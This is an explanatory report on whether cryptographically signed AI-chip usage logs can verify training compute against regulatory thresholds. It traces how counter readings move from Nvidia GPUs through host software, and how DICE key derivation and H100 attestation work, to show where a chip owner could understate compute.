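# Can a signed AI chip usage log be trusted? From hardware counters to log entries

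## What must be true for a signed usage log to be believed?

AI developers train their largest models on thousands of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that work together for weeks or months. The number of arithmetic operations in such a run, its training compute, is a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be, so some lawmakers and many treaty proposals base obligations on it. A usage log records how many operations a chip has performed over some period. Under proposals for "on-chip metering", the chip keeps this log itself and signs it cryptographically, so that a regulator or a foreign government could read the total without relying on the chip owner's word.

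A valid signature ties a log entry to a particular device and, with additional mechanisms, to the firmware on that device. It doesn't show that the number in the entry matches the work the chip did. That depends on everything that happened to the number before it was signed.

### A reporting line and a hypothetical cluster

The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold in operations. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text as consolidated on 27 July 2026). This classification brings extra duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Providers have two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office after meeting the threshold, according to Mondaq's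 *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. The threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated, though the Commission had not committed to doing so.

Now take a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in real training spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose these average 40% of their peak over 30 days. The cluster performs

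10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just above the EU's line if all of that work went into one model. If the logs understate the work by 5%, the total becomes 9.85 × 10²⁴ and the run drops below the line. The owner has hidden no chips and no buildings. The understatement amounts to a reported average of 38% of peak where the truth was 40%, and an inspector who can only count chips and days learns that the cluster could have performed anything up to 2.59 × 10²⁵ operations.

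A log must understate the true total, N, by at least 1 − 10²⁵/N to bring the logged total down to the 10²⁵ threshold. That is 3.6% here, but 50% for a run of 2 × 10²⁵. Small errors therefore matter only close to the threshold, but owners choose the size of their runs, and some will deliberately choose sizes close to it.

A 5% discrepancy would hardly matter under the current EU rule. The European Commission (2025) lists a hardware-based way of estimating training compute in the annex to its guidelines, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives the permitted error as 30%, whichever method the provider uses. Honest estimates of the hypothetical run could therefore fall on either side of 10²⁵. A provider presumably may not report a figure it knows to be too low, but proving that it had done so would be hard. A signed log is worth having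 under a stricter rule, such as a treaty cap where each side wants to know that the other has not gone slightly over.

### Why put the meter on the chip?

Regulators depend on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none has an independent technical way to check a reported compute figure.

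People who want to move the meter into the hardware have different uses for it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, mainly wants better-targeted export controls. One mechanism in its *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) is a licence that a chip uses up as it computes, which requires a meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), based on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, proposes signed compute totals as evidence that a developer has met its reporting duties.

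*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) considers the most demanding use, verification between rival states. The paper argues that major states will not restrain their own AI development without credible assurance that competitors are doing the same. Inspection thorough enough to give that assurance would also expose technical secrets, and might speed up the race by spreading them. A neutral inspector could solve this problem by reporting only whether each side complied, but it is very hard to find one that all the major powers would trust. The paper proposes that a device on the chip fill that role by releasing only a claim such as "this model took fewer than X operations".

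There are also practical reasons to check compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that frontier training requires it, that large clusters are hard to hide, that chips can't be copied like files, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, which weakens the case for checking compute, and no meter can fix that. Ansari treats this trend as the best-documented threat to compute rules of every kind.

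### Counters, signatures and roots of trust

A performance counter is a register, a small storage cell on the chip, that goes up whenever a certain hardware event occurs, such as a matrix instruction completing or a block of data arriving from memory. Chip makers include these counters so that programmers can debug their code and find out why it runs slowly. Firmware is the code that runs beneath the operating system, on small management processors inside the chip or on its board, and the logging firmware is the part that reads counters and writes log entries.

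To sign a log entry, the device combines it with a private key, which it never discloses, to produce a short string called a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the entry. The check establishes that the holder of the private key signed exactly the logged number of operations, but not that the number is correct. It would pass even if the log recorded 5% fewer operations than the chip performed. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about the security modules that do the signing, noting that correct processing does not make the output trustworthy if the input is corrupt.

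The inspector also needs some reason to trust the firmware. When a chip starts up, the first code to run is the boot ROM, which is part of the silicon and can't be replaced after manufacture. It checks the next piece of firmware before running it, and that piece checks the one after. The boot ROM and the small amount of hardware it relies on are the root of trust. Nothing checks the root, so a flaw there undermines all the later checks.

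Attestation lets outsiders see the outcome. The device signs a statement that gives its identity and the cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of the firmware it has loaded. Engineers call these hashes "measurements", but they are unrelated to counter readings. An inspector who recognises the hash knows which program wrote the log, but has to study that program to learn whether it counts correctly.

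The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the log to be true. The signature depends on the root of trust, the key storage and the signing code, while the logged number also depends on the counter circuit, the internal wiring, the logging firmware and any other code that can write to the counter. Much of the argument over signed logs is about how to shorten that second list.

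### From event to log entry

A number passes through six stages between the chip's arithmetic and the inspector. The reading path runs from the counter circuit to the signed entry, but the stages before and after it matter just as much.

1. Event. The chip completes a unit of work that the scheme counts. Every operation that matters must produce such an event, and the conversion from events to operations must be right, since one matrix instruction stands for a great many multiplications and additions. If the owner can train on a part of the chip that nobody counts, all the later stages can work perfectly and the total will still be too low. O'Gara and colleagues leave the choice of quantity open; their candidates include arithmetic operations, memory traffic and clock cycles.

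2. Counter. The register goes up, and must never miss an event, run backwards or start again unnoticed. Ordinary performance counters fail here, because the user can reset them. Size matters too: at 40% of peak, a 64-bit register that counted single operations would fill up in about 13 hours. So does loss of power. Permanent memory is too slow to record every increment, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest a backup every hour or so, plus a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest value when the power fails. Without the capacitor, each cut could erase up to an hour's work, and 26 well-timed cuts per chip would bring the hypothetical run under the line.

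3. Read. The logging firmware fetches the value. It must get the current value of the right counter, with no chance for other code to substitute a different one on the way, and it needs a clock that the owner cannot slow down or set back.

4. Aggregation and formatting. Firmware subtracts the previous reading, converts events into operations, adds up the chip's units and attaches a time, a device identifier and a sequence number. The code has to be correct, and it has to be the code that the inspector believes is running. One wrong conversion factor is enough to produce a 5% error. Totals for a whole cluster need more care, because chips pass partial results to each other; Petrie and colleagues would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, so that the operations behind it enter the sum once and only once.

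5. Signing. The private key must exist only inside the chip, and it must sign only what the logging firmware produced. If the host can submit text of its own for signature, or if someone extracts the key, every entry is worthless, however good the counter.

6. Delivery. Entries leave through the owner's server and the owner's network. The owner cannot alter a signed entry undetected, but can withhold it, send an old one again, or leave out whole chips. The inspector therefore needs sequence numbers, a list of the chips that exist, and a rule that gaps count against the owner. Petrie and colleagues go further with what they call compute accounting, in which the declared workloads and the verified idle time must add up to everything the data centre could have done. In the hypothetical cluster that would mean vouching for the unused 60% as well as the used 40%.

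The signature protects the number from the fifth stage onwards, and only against alteration.

### The owner as adversary

In a metering scheme, the suspect is the chip's owner, who runs the work on it. The owner controls the host (the server with its operating system and drivers), the power, the cooling and the network. The owner also keeps the chip for its whole working life, which O'Gara and colleagues assume is about three years, and has time to practise on spares. The owner may also be a state with its own semiconductor laboratories.

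Chip makers developed commercial security largely for customers who rent machines from a cloud provider and want to keep their data secret from the provider and other tenants. Confidential computing does this by isolating and encrypting the customer's work. The customer wants the protection to hold, and the provider, which has physical access to the machines, would risk its contracts and reputation by breaking it. With a usage log, the owner of the data and the holder of the machine are on the same side, and are often the same company, while the party that needs protection is an inspector somewhere else. CNAS acknowledges that commercial mechanisms of this kind are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

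An inspector also has different security priorities from a cloud customer. A flaw that exposes a model's weights to the host may seriously harm the customer, but it doesn't affect the inspector, because the owner already had the weights. The inspector needs to worry more about a flaw that lets the host write to a counter, which makes the log untrustworthy but would barely affect the customer.

O'Gara and colleagues borrow a distinction between attackers who spend little and fear discovery, attackers who spend heavily but still want to avoid it, and attackers who do not care whether they are discovered. Falsified logs are mainly a concern with owners who want to avoid discovery, because an owner who does not care can stop handing over logs.

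Proposals differ on how strong the protection has to be. Petrie and colleagues call for enclosures that withstand tampering even by highly motivated states. Ansari sets a lower bar, modeled on nuclear safeguards. Cheating should cost companies and criminal groups more than complying, and cheating by a state should leave traces for inspectors to find later. Ansari adds that laboratory attacks on single chips do not scale to thousands. In the hypothetical cluster, however, only 355 chips would have to log nothing to bring the logged total below 10²⁵. Silent chips in a busy cluster would look odd, and so few would be enough only if the true total were just above the threshold, but inspectors probably should not rely too heavily on attacks being hard to scale.

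### How mature is on-chip metering?

Ansari sorts 20 governance mechanisms into four grades of readiness and puts on-chip metering in the third, "requires R&D". This grade covers levels 2–3 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning the mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype. The grade comes from a review of published work, with the more cautious view taken where sources disagreed, so it summarises expert opinion, not hardware tests. Ansari grades remote attestation that builds on existing commercial chips as "near-term", at levels 4–6, so signing the log is closer to ready than metering the usage.

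Ansari's survey describes three designs. One scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Another puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the accelerator to monitor the accelerator's inputs and outputs. The cheapest adapts the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU. Ansari considers this design the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and firmware interfaces give access to them.

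Ansari relies on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. But the experts whose views the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected on hardware verification between states were divided. The optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the pessimists thought it impossible. For domestic rules and cooperative providers, Ansari thinks adapted counters could serve in the near term.

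## How do counter readings leave a GPU today?

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already report how busy they are, and operators of large clusters collect these reports to find idle chips and failing parts. The cheapest metering design in Ansari's survey adapts the existing counters, so it would start from this reporting system. Most of the path that the readings take lies outside the GPU, in software that the owner installs and can change.

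### From the counter to the dashboard

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres, is a convenient example because Nvidia has documented its host software in some detail. Nvidia's *Architecture* page shows a chain from the GPU through the kernel driver, the management software NVML and DCGM, and a monitoring agent to an export step.

When a chip in the hypothetical cluster works at 40% of its peak, registers on the chip record the activity, and other monitors record power, temperature and clock speed. The GPU System Processor (GSP), a microcontroller on the chip, runs the firmware that manages the GPU. It takes requests from the kernel driver, the part of the operating system that controls the GPU. Nvidia doesn't publish the internal route of each reading, but management readings probably pass through the GSP because the driver sends its management requests there.

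The driver passes the value to NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library, which other programs use to query the GPU. DCGM, the Data Center GPU Manager, is a background service that collects these values from the GPUs in a server. The agent takes DCGM's figures and checks whether the machine is healthy. It then converts everything to a standard telemetry format and sends it to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer sees a graph.

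| Component | Where it runs | What it does with the reading | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters and monitors | GPU | Record events, power, temperature and clock speed | Nvidia, at the design stage; in ordinary mode the host can also write to control and status registers |
| GSP firmware | GPU | Serves the driver's management requests | Nvidia, which signs it; the owner chooses the driver release that usually carries it |
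| Kernel driver | Host | Fetches the value from the GPU | The owner |
| NVML and DCGM | Host | Pass on and collect values | The owner |
| Fleet Intelligence agent | Host | Assesses, reformats and exports | The owner |
| Cloud service | Nvidia's servers | Stores values, draws graphs, produces reports | Nvidia |

Changing the host software takes no special equipment. To find out how security works inside Nvidia's H100, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, added tracing code to the open-source parts of the driver and loaded modified libraries to observe the closed parts. They only observed the software, but an owner with the same access could make the driver or a library return a reading of 38% instead of 40%.

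The agent also has ordinary settings that would matter to an inspector. Nvidia's configuration guide explains how to change the collection interval and switch off individual components. Its example collects data every two minutes and leaves out the component that reads DCGM's profiling counters. According to Nvidia's *Usage* page, a user with administrator rights can also stop the agent or withdraw the machine from the service. These options are sensible for a monitoring tool because the customer wants the data.

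The agent collects GPU metrics on power, temperature, clocks, utilisation, memory and error events (Nvidia, 2026), but it doesn't log operations. An inspector who wanted the total number of operations would have to estimate it from utilisation samples, clock speeds and assumptions about the workload. The assumptions alone could easily introduce a 5% error.

Accidental faults also occur on this path. The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list fixes for duplicate serial numbers on GB200 GPUs, a link-error metric that showed only zeros, and GPUs that the dashboard still listed as "up" after certain errors. The agent also used to abandon the whole export of machine information when the management library couldn't see one of the GPUs in a server. It now exports the data for the GPUs that remain visible. This makes the dashboard more useful to an operator, but an inspector might well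 prefer the old behaviour, since it made a missing GPU harder to overlook.

### The security processors inside the GPU

The GPU end of the path is much harder for an owner to change and for an outsider to examine. Nvidia's public overviews include diagrams showing three security-related microcontrollers, but little explanation of what they do. Gu and colleagues pieced together their roles from the driver's traffic, Nvidia's patents, a conference talk and a post on the company's developer forum. They ran their experiments only on the H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell and then Vera Rubin.

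The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the GSP's firmware. The GSP then manages the GPU and exchanges commands with the kernel driver. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of these commands. In confidential-computing mode, the GSP and the driver also agree on encryption keys. The third microcontroller, the Secure Processor (SEC2), exists for confidential computing. It verifies and decrypts incoming data and wipes memory that a user has finished with. According to the patents, it also produces the attestation report and is the only processor with access to the device identity key, the secret key that Nvidia burns into each chip.

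The boot order comes from the forum post, by an Nvidia engineer, and the details of how the GSP starts come from the driver:

1. Some boards carry an external security chip, Microchip's CEC1736. This chip and the FSP's own boot ROM each check the FSP's firmware before it runs.
2. The kernel driver unpacks two firmware images for the GSP and places them in ordinary, unprotected server memory. It sends the FSP the address of the first image, with its hash, public key and signature.
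3. The FSP copies the first image and verifies the signature, and the image can then run.
4. The first image copies the second, which contains the main management firmware, into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it on the GSP.
5. The GSP starts SEC2.

The GSP firmware, which probably handles the readings, reaches the GPU through the owner's driver and memory. If the owner altered it on the way, the signature check would fail. But Nvidia typically ships this firmware with the driver, so an owner can choose the firmware version by choosing a driver release. An inspector who had approved one version would have to check that the chip was still running it.

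Gu and colleagues could not fully establish which processor does what. In the conference talk, Nvidia staff said the FSP sets up confidential-computing mode and handles attestation, while the patents describe SEC2 doing both. The certificates don't help much, because the device identity certificate corresponds to the boot ROM of a third processor, the GSP. The handover from the GSP to SEC2 takes place inside the chip, where the researchers could not observe it. Driver code for Blackwell suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP in that generation, which would reverse part of the order above. Gu and colleagues think Nvidia is probably moving early security functions into SEC2 as its designs evolve.

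They also argue that it makes no difference to security whether the FSP or SEC2 performs attestation, since both are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right for a cloud customer who trusts Nvidia and treats the whole GPU as one unit, but it is less convincing for a foreign government that wants to review the trusted computing base. Its reviewers need to know which code can use the signing key, and whether that changes between generations.

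If the patents are right, the GSP handles management requests and a separate processor, SEC2, signs attestation reports. This split complicates signing a usage log. Gu and colleagues describe no channel through which the GSP could pass a reading to SEC2 for signature, and adding one would require at least new firmware.

### Confidential-computing mode disables the counters

The most obvious way to protect a reading would be to turn on the GPU's existing confidential-computing mode. Normally, administrators on the host can read and modify the GPU's control and status registers through a window in the server's address space. Confidential-computing mode turns on a firewall that blocks access to most of that window.

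Gu and colleagues measured the effect by reading the entire 16-megabyte window four bytes at a time, first with the mode off and then with it on, which took about 4.2 million reads each time. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads (roughly 333,000) returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 did. They couldn't tell what those fields contain because Nvidia doesn't document the registers, and they call on the company to explain why it leaves them exposed. They tested only reading, so the experiment doesn't show which registers the host can still change.

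But Nvidia disables the performance counters in the same mode. When it introduced confidential computing on the H100, Nvidia said that with the full protections on, "all performance counters have been disabled" to prevent their use in side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect information. Frequent counts of instructions and memory traffic might reveal a good deal about the model a customer is running, so cloud customers would reasonably want the counters off.

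*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper that Nvidia revised in August 2025 to cover Blackwell, states the same rule for both generations. An owner can therefore run a GPU either with working counters and open registers or with closed registers and no counters. The host selects the mode, and the change takes effect when the GPU resets.

A third option, a developer mode called CC-DevTools, restores the counters so that programmers can find out why their code runs slowly under confidential computing. Nvidia's two accounts of it differ. The H100 announcement calls it a partial mode "with security protections disabled and performance counters enabled", while Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all the encryption paths stay on and only access to the counters changes. Nvidia doesn't say whether the mode disables the firewall, which is the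 protection that matters for a usage log. If it does, and the encryption stays on, both descriptions could be accurate.

Nvidia also doesn't state in either text whether an attestation report shows when a GPU is in developer mode. It plausibly does, since Gu and colleagues found that the report includes hashes of configuration as well as firmware. An inspector would want to confirm this before accepting counter readings from a GPU reported to be in a protected mode.

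According to the white paper, developer mode "unblocks" access to the counters, which suggests that in full protection the circuits may still work and Nvidia only blocks access to them. If so, a metering scheme might use future firmware that reads the counters inside the GPU and releases only a signed daily total. This would make the side-channel objection much weaker, because one number a day would reveal far less about a model than a trace with thousands of samples a second. If Nvidia stops the counting itself, the scheme would need a different mode or different hardware.

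### From opt-in monitoring to export controls

When Nvidia announced its monitoring service in December 2025, it described the software as optional and customer-installed. It also said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Data-centre owners, operators and cloud tenants can use it for free.

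Besides telemetry, Fleet Intelligence offers an integrity check. According to Nvidia's release announcement, the agent gets signed evidence from the GPU and sends it to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares it with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and Nvidia's *RPM Installation* page adds that it applies to systems outside confidential-computing mode. These are the systems where the counters work and the host can freely access the registers.

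On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the service, which had been optional for them (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The stated aim is to combat smuggling, and the announcement came in the week that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer lawmakers' questions about how the company's advanced chips had ended up in China. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia says that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company will also check customers' sites after delivery.

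The announcement gave neither a start date nor the exact method for checking location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the location check combines server telemetry and communications latency. Latency can help because a signal takes time to travel, so the reply time puts an upper limit on how far away the machine can be.

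None of these reports mentions an obligation to log operations. The requirement concerns the identity and location of chips, which is an easier problem than metering. The evidence is weaker for Hopper GPUs because the agent supports them without attestation. For a neocloud that uses H100s, the service therefore relies entirely on the host software to report which chips are installed. The requirement may also give some users a reason to deceive the tool for the first time. A provider that had moved chips to a forbidden destination would still be running the agent on its own servers, with administrator rights.

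Stopping the agent would be noticeable. Since version 1.4, the agent has sent a dedicated signal with each export to show that it is running, and Nvidia can see when a machine stops sending it. But a machine that the provider never enrolled sends no signal, so only sales records or a site visit would reveal that it was missing.

### Does the GPU sign its readings?

Fleet Intelligence uses the same agent to send telemetry and attestation evidence, and some press accounts conflate the two. According to Nvidia's announcement, the agent obtains "measurements" from the GPU at run time, which are signed with keys on the device. These are firmware measurements, not counter readings, but the shared term adds to the confusion. Converge Digest writes that the service "cryptographically validates GPU firmware and runtime integrity" shortly after listing the utilisation, power and error figures it collects,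 so a reader could easily conclude that the GPU authenticates those figures too.

The H100 attestation report that Gu and colleagues examined contains 64 records, each with a hash of a measured component, and a separate block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* page, which explains the results of an attestation check, lists similar items, such as the driver version and whether the measurements match the reference values. The verifier also supplies a nonce, a fresh number that must come back in the report, so that nobody can submit an old report.

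Telemetry takes a different route. When an administrator enrols a machine, the agent exchanges an account key for a token, stores it on the host and uses it to send data from then on. According to the *Usage* page, the service has separate addresses for metrics, logs and nonces. The token shows that the data came from someone with the credentials of an enrolled machine, but it is unrelated to the GPU's identity key, and an administrator can read it.

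The GPU probably signs only firmware measurements, not individual counter readings. Nvidia doesn't describe signed readings in any of this documentation. It doesn't expressly rule them out, and the GPU firmware is closed, so this isn't proven. But the agent assesses and reformats the values before exporting them, and a signature on an original value would be useful only if both reached the cloud together. The agent's published package list also separates attestation from export.

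In the example, a chip that worked at 40% could pass its daily integrity check while the agent reported 38%. It would pass because the firmware on the GPU would be exactly what Nvidia released. The false number would have come from the driver, a library or the agent, which all run on the owner's host.

In confidential-computing mode, session keys protect messages between the GSP and the driver from tampering by a third party. These keys would not give an inspector a signed reading even if the counters worked. The GSP and the driver hold the same keys, so either could have produced a given message, and an outsider cannot tell whether a number came from the GPU or from the driver.

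Version 1.5 of Fleet Intelligence added another signature by letting customers request their inventory report as a PDF signed with an Nvidia certificate. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* for version 1.1 described only an unsigned spreadsheet file. The signature shows that Nvidia issued the document and that nobody has edited it since, so an auditor can detect whether a provider deleted rows before handing it over. But the inventory still comes from agents on the provider's machines, so if an agent sent a false entry, Nvidia would sign that too.

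## What does a chip's signature prove?

Nvidia's GPUs sign hashes of their firmware but probably don't sign counter readings. Future firmware could add a reading to the signed text. Suppose chip 4,127 in the hypothetical cluster then reports 3.28 × 10¹⁹ operations for one day, the number it would perform at 38% of its peak, with a valid signature. An inspector's conclusions would depend on where the signing key came from, who else could have a copy, and how the key relates to the firmware that wrote the entry.

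### How a chip gets its identity key

A chip derives its signing keys from a secret number that differs from chip to chip. The main standard for doing this is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from an industry body, the Trusted Computing Group. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* specifies details that the standard leaves open, including how the secret gets into the chip.

The manufacturer can inject the chip's secret. A machine at the factory generates a random number, prepares a certificate for the matching public key, writes the number permanently into the chip and destroys its own copy. No outsider can confirm that the copy was destroyed. At 32 bytes each, the secrets of all 10,000 chips in the cluster would fit in a 320-kilobyte file. The hashes of released firmware are usually not secret, so anyone with that file could probably compute the later keys on a laptop and sign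 log entries for every chip. Ansari's point that laboratory attacks on single chips don't scale to thousands doesn't apply here, because the factory could copy each secret as it writes it into the chip.

The chip can also generate a number itself. Google's profile combines this internal number with an external one that the factory injects, each of at least 256 bits:

device secret = KDF(internal number, external number).

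A KDF (key derivation function) is a one-way function that turns one secret into another. A factory that kept the external number would still not have the internal one. But a dishonest manufacturer could build in a random number generator whose output it can predict, or a test port that reads the stored number, and the rest of the procedure would look correct.

The internal number may instead come from a physically unclonable function (PUF), which measures tiny accidental differences between the chip's circuits and reproduces the same number each time the chip starts. The chip then doesn't have to store the number while the power is off, which leaves less for a physical attacker to read. A PUF does little against a dishonest designer, who could still add a hidden way to read its output.

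The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) notes that the manufacturer or the owner may know the secret, depending on how it was put into the chip. This may be fine when the chip protects its owner, but in a metering scheme, an owner who knows the secret can forge log entries.

### Who certifies the key, and who revokes it

Someone has to vouch that a public key belongs to a particular chip, say chip 4,127. The manufacturer does this by signing a certificate that links the two. But the manufacturer could also create another key pair on an ordinary computer and certify it as chip 4,127's. It wouldn't need the real chip's private key, so this would work however carefully the chip had generated that key. Signatures made with the substitute key would pass every cryptographic check.

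A government that can compel the manufacturer could use the same power, and could also order the company to keep copies of injected secrets. A developer friendly to that government might then move a chip to an undeclared site while a computer impersonated the chip and reported it idle. The government could also fabricate entries to accuse a rival of exceeding a limit. How much this matters depends on who is inspecting whom. An American inspector reading logs from Nvidia GPUs abroad may welcome American control of the certificates. A Chinese inspector reading logs from a data centre in Texas would be relying on a company that the US government can compel, which is one reason to consider shared control of signing keys.

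One scheme in Google's profile could limit the damage. The manufacturer keeps a hash of every chip's public key in a database, and a certificate authority issues certificates on demand for the keys on file. Google considers it a drawback that giving the authority the whole list would reveal how many devices exist, but an inspector would want that information. If both sides received the list when the chips left the factory, they could spot any keys the manufacturer added later. Detecting fictitious chips that were on the list from the start would require counting the real ones.

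The manufacturer also controls revocation, the withdrawal of certificates for keys that are no longer trustworthy. Nvidia runs an online service that reports each certificate's status as good, revoked or unknown. According to Nvidia, the verifier checks a nonce in the response, so an owner can't reuse an old "good" response after a revocation. But Nvidia could leave a leaked key's certificate unrevoked, or revoke the certificates of an honest owner in another country, making that owner's logs useless. If the device secret itself leaks, issuing a new certificate doesn't help, because whoever has the secret can derive the new keys too. Unless the hardware can accept a new secret, the inspector has to stop relying on that chip.

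### How DICE ties keys to firmware

DICE makes the keys depend on the firmware as well as on the chip. When the chip starts, the DICE code hashes the first layer of firmware before running it and mixes the hash with the device secret. The Trusted Computing Group lets manufacturers choose the formula. One option is

HMAC(device secret, H(first firmware layer)),

where H is a cryptographic hash and HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key. The result is a new secret, from which nobody can feasibly work back to the device secret. DICE blocks access to the device secret until the next reset and hands only the new one to the first layer.

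Google extends this to any number of layers. If S₀ is the device secret and F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the boot loader, the management firmware and the logging firmware, then

S₁ = KDF(S₀, H(F₁))

S₂ = KDF(S₁, H(F₂))

S₃ = KDF(S₂, H(F₃)).

In addition to the code, each hash in Google's profile covers the configuration, the authority that approves the firmware, and a mode such as normal, debug or recovery. The same firmware therefore gets different keys in debug mode than in normal mode.

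Each layer hands over to the next as follows:

1. It hashes the next layer, with the configuration, and computes the next secret.
2. It derives a public and a private key from that secret.
3. It signs a certificate for the new public key with its own private key, and includes the next layer's hash.
4. It erases or locks its own secret.
5. It starts the next layer and passes on the new secret and the certificate.

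The certificates form a chain from the manufacturer to the logging firmware. The keys in this chain should sign only certificates, so the last layer certifies a separate attestation key to sign reports. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024) defines the evidence as extensions to X.509 certificates, the format that websites also use. The group released a revised draft for public review in July 2026.

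The certificates can't date a log entry, because the chip creates them early in its start-up, when it has no reliable clock. Google suggests giving them a nominal start date in March 2018 and an expiry date at the end of 9999. The inspector has to date entries another way, for instance by sending a fresh nonce each day.

### One changed byte, and an exploit after start-up

Suppose the logging firmware, F₃, multiplies its count by a correction factor that it stores as a percentage in a single byte. The correct value is 100, and the owner changes it to 95. Every entry is now 5% too low, enough to bring the hypothetical run below 10²⁵ operations. But the change gives F₃ a completely different hash, so S₃ and the keys derived from it also change. S₁ and S₂ stay the same, because nothing before F₃ has changed. The altered firmware can't compute the old key, since it would need S₂, which the management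 firmware erased or locked before handing over control.

The altered firmware still gets a valid certificate, because the management firmware signs one for whatever key results and includes the new hash. Secure boot may refuse to run the altered code, but if it doesn't, the log will have a valid chain of signatures back to the manufacturer. The inspector has to compare the hash with a list of approved versions to notice the change.

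An exploit after start-up leaves no such trace. Suppose the approved firmware starts normally, and the owner later sends it a malformed message that triggers a bug and changes the factor to 95 in working memory. DICE hashed F₃ before F₃ ran and won't hash it again until the next reset. S₃, the attestation key and the certificates are still the ones the inspector expects, so the false entries pass. A restart undoes the change, but the owner controls the host and can repeat the exploit after every restart.

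The exploit might also leak a secret, which the Trusted Computing Group warns may allow impersonation. With S₃, the owner can sign as the approved logging firmware on any computer. S₂ is even more useful, because the owner can derive from it the key for any version of the logging firmware whose hash and settings are known. The standard's suggested remedy is to update the layer that leaked, which changes its secret. But the old certificates would still verify, so the inspector would also have to stop accepting the old version's hash.

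The start of the chain has a similar problem, because the standard lets a manufacturer update the DICE code itself and nothing measures those updates. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that customers have to trust the update process. A manufacturer, or a government directing it, could therefore change the hashing code without changing any key or certificate.

### The H100's certificates and attestation report

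*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the H100 study, describes the attacker Nvidia had in mind. This attacker controls the server and may try to replace the GPU's firmware, but doesn't open the chip package and probe the wiring to its memory, which Nvidia's threat model treats as impractical.

The H100's key derivation resembles DICE, although Gu and colleagues don't establish that it follows the standard. The GPU mixes a secret in its fuses with specific firmware measurements to derive an attestation key, and the device identity key signs a certificate for it. A verifier then proceeds in five steps:

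1. It collects five certificates. The attestation and device identity certificates come from the GPU, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks the signatures up the chain and asks Nvidia's service whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. It obtains the attestation report and checks the signature against the attestation certificate.
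4. It reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the start-up firmware on the GPU's board) from the report, downloads the reference files for those versions from Nvidia, and checks the signatures on the files.
5. It compares the measurements in the report's 64 records with the values that the reference files allow. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

Gu and colleagues don't specify which measurements are used to derive the attestation key. The GSP's first firmware image has loaded by the time the key is derived, but the main management firmware, which probably handles counter readings, may load too late to affect it. If so, a change to the main firmware would show up only in the measurement records, and a stolen attestation key would still work after that firmware was updated.

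In Nvidia's design, a local verifier runs in a protected virtual machine on the customer's rented server. An inspector can't accept a "pass" from software on the suspect's machine, and would need to send the nonce, receive the raw report and check it elsewhere. Nvidia's reference values are also the wrong standard for an inspector, because a match shows only that Nvidia released the firmware, not that the inspector has studied that version.

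### What the report leaves out

The current version of NVIDIA's list has 31 claims that a verifier can make about a GPU. Many of them only confirm that a certificate or reference file was in order. For an inspector, the evidence comes down to this:

| An inspector's question | What the evidence contains |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU, and which one? | A certificate chain with its revocation status, a hardware model and a device identifier |
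| Which firmware is on it? | Driver and VBIOS versions, and whether the measurements match Nvidia's values |
| Is the report new? | Whether the nonce matches |
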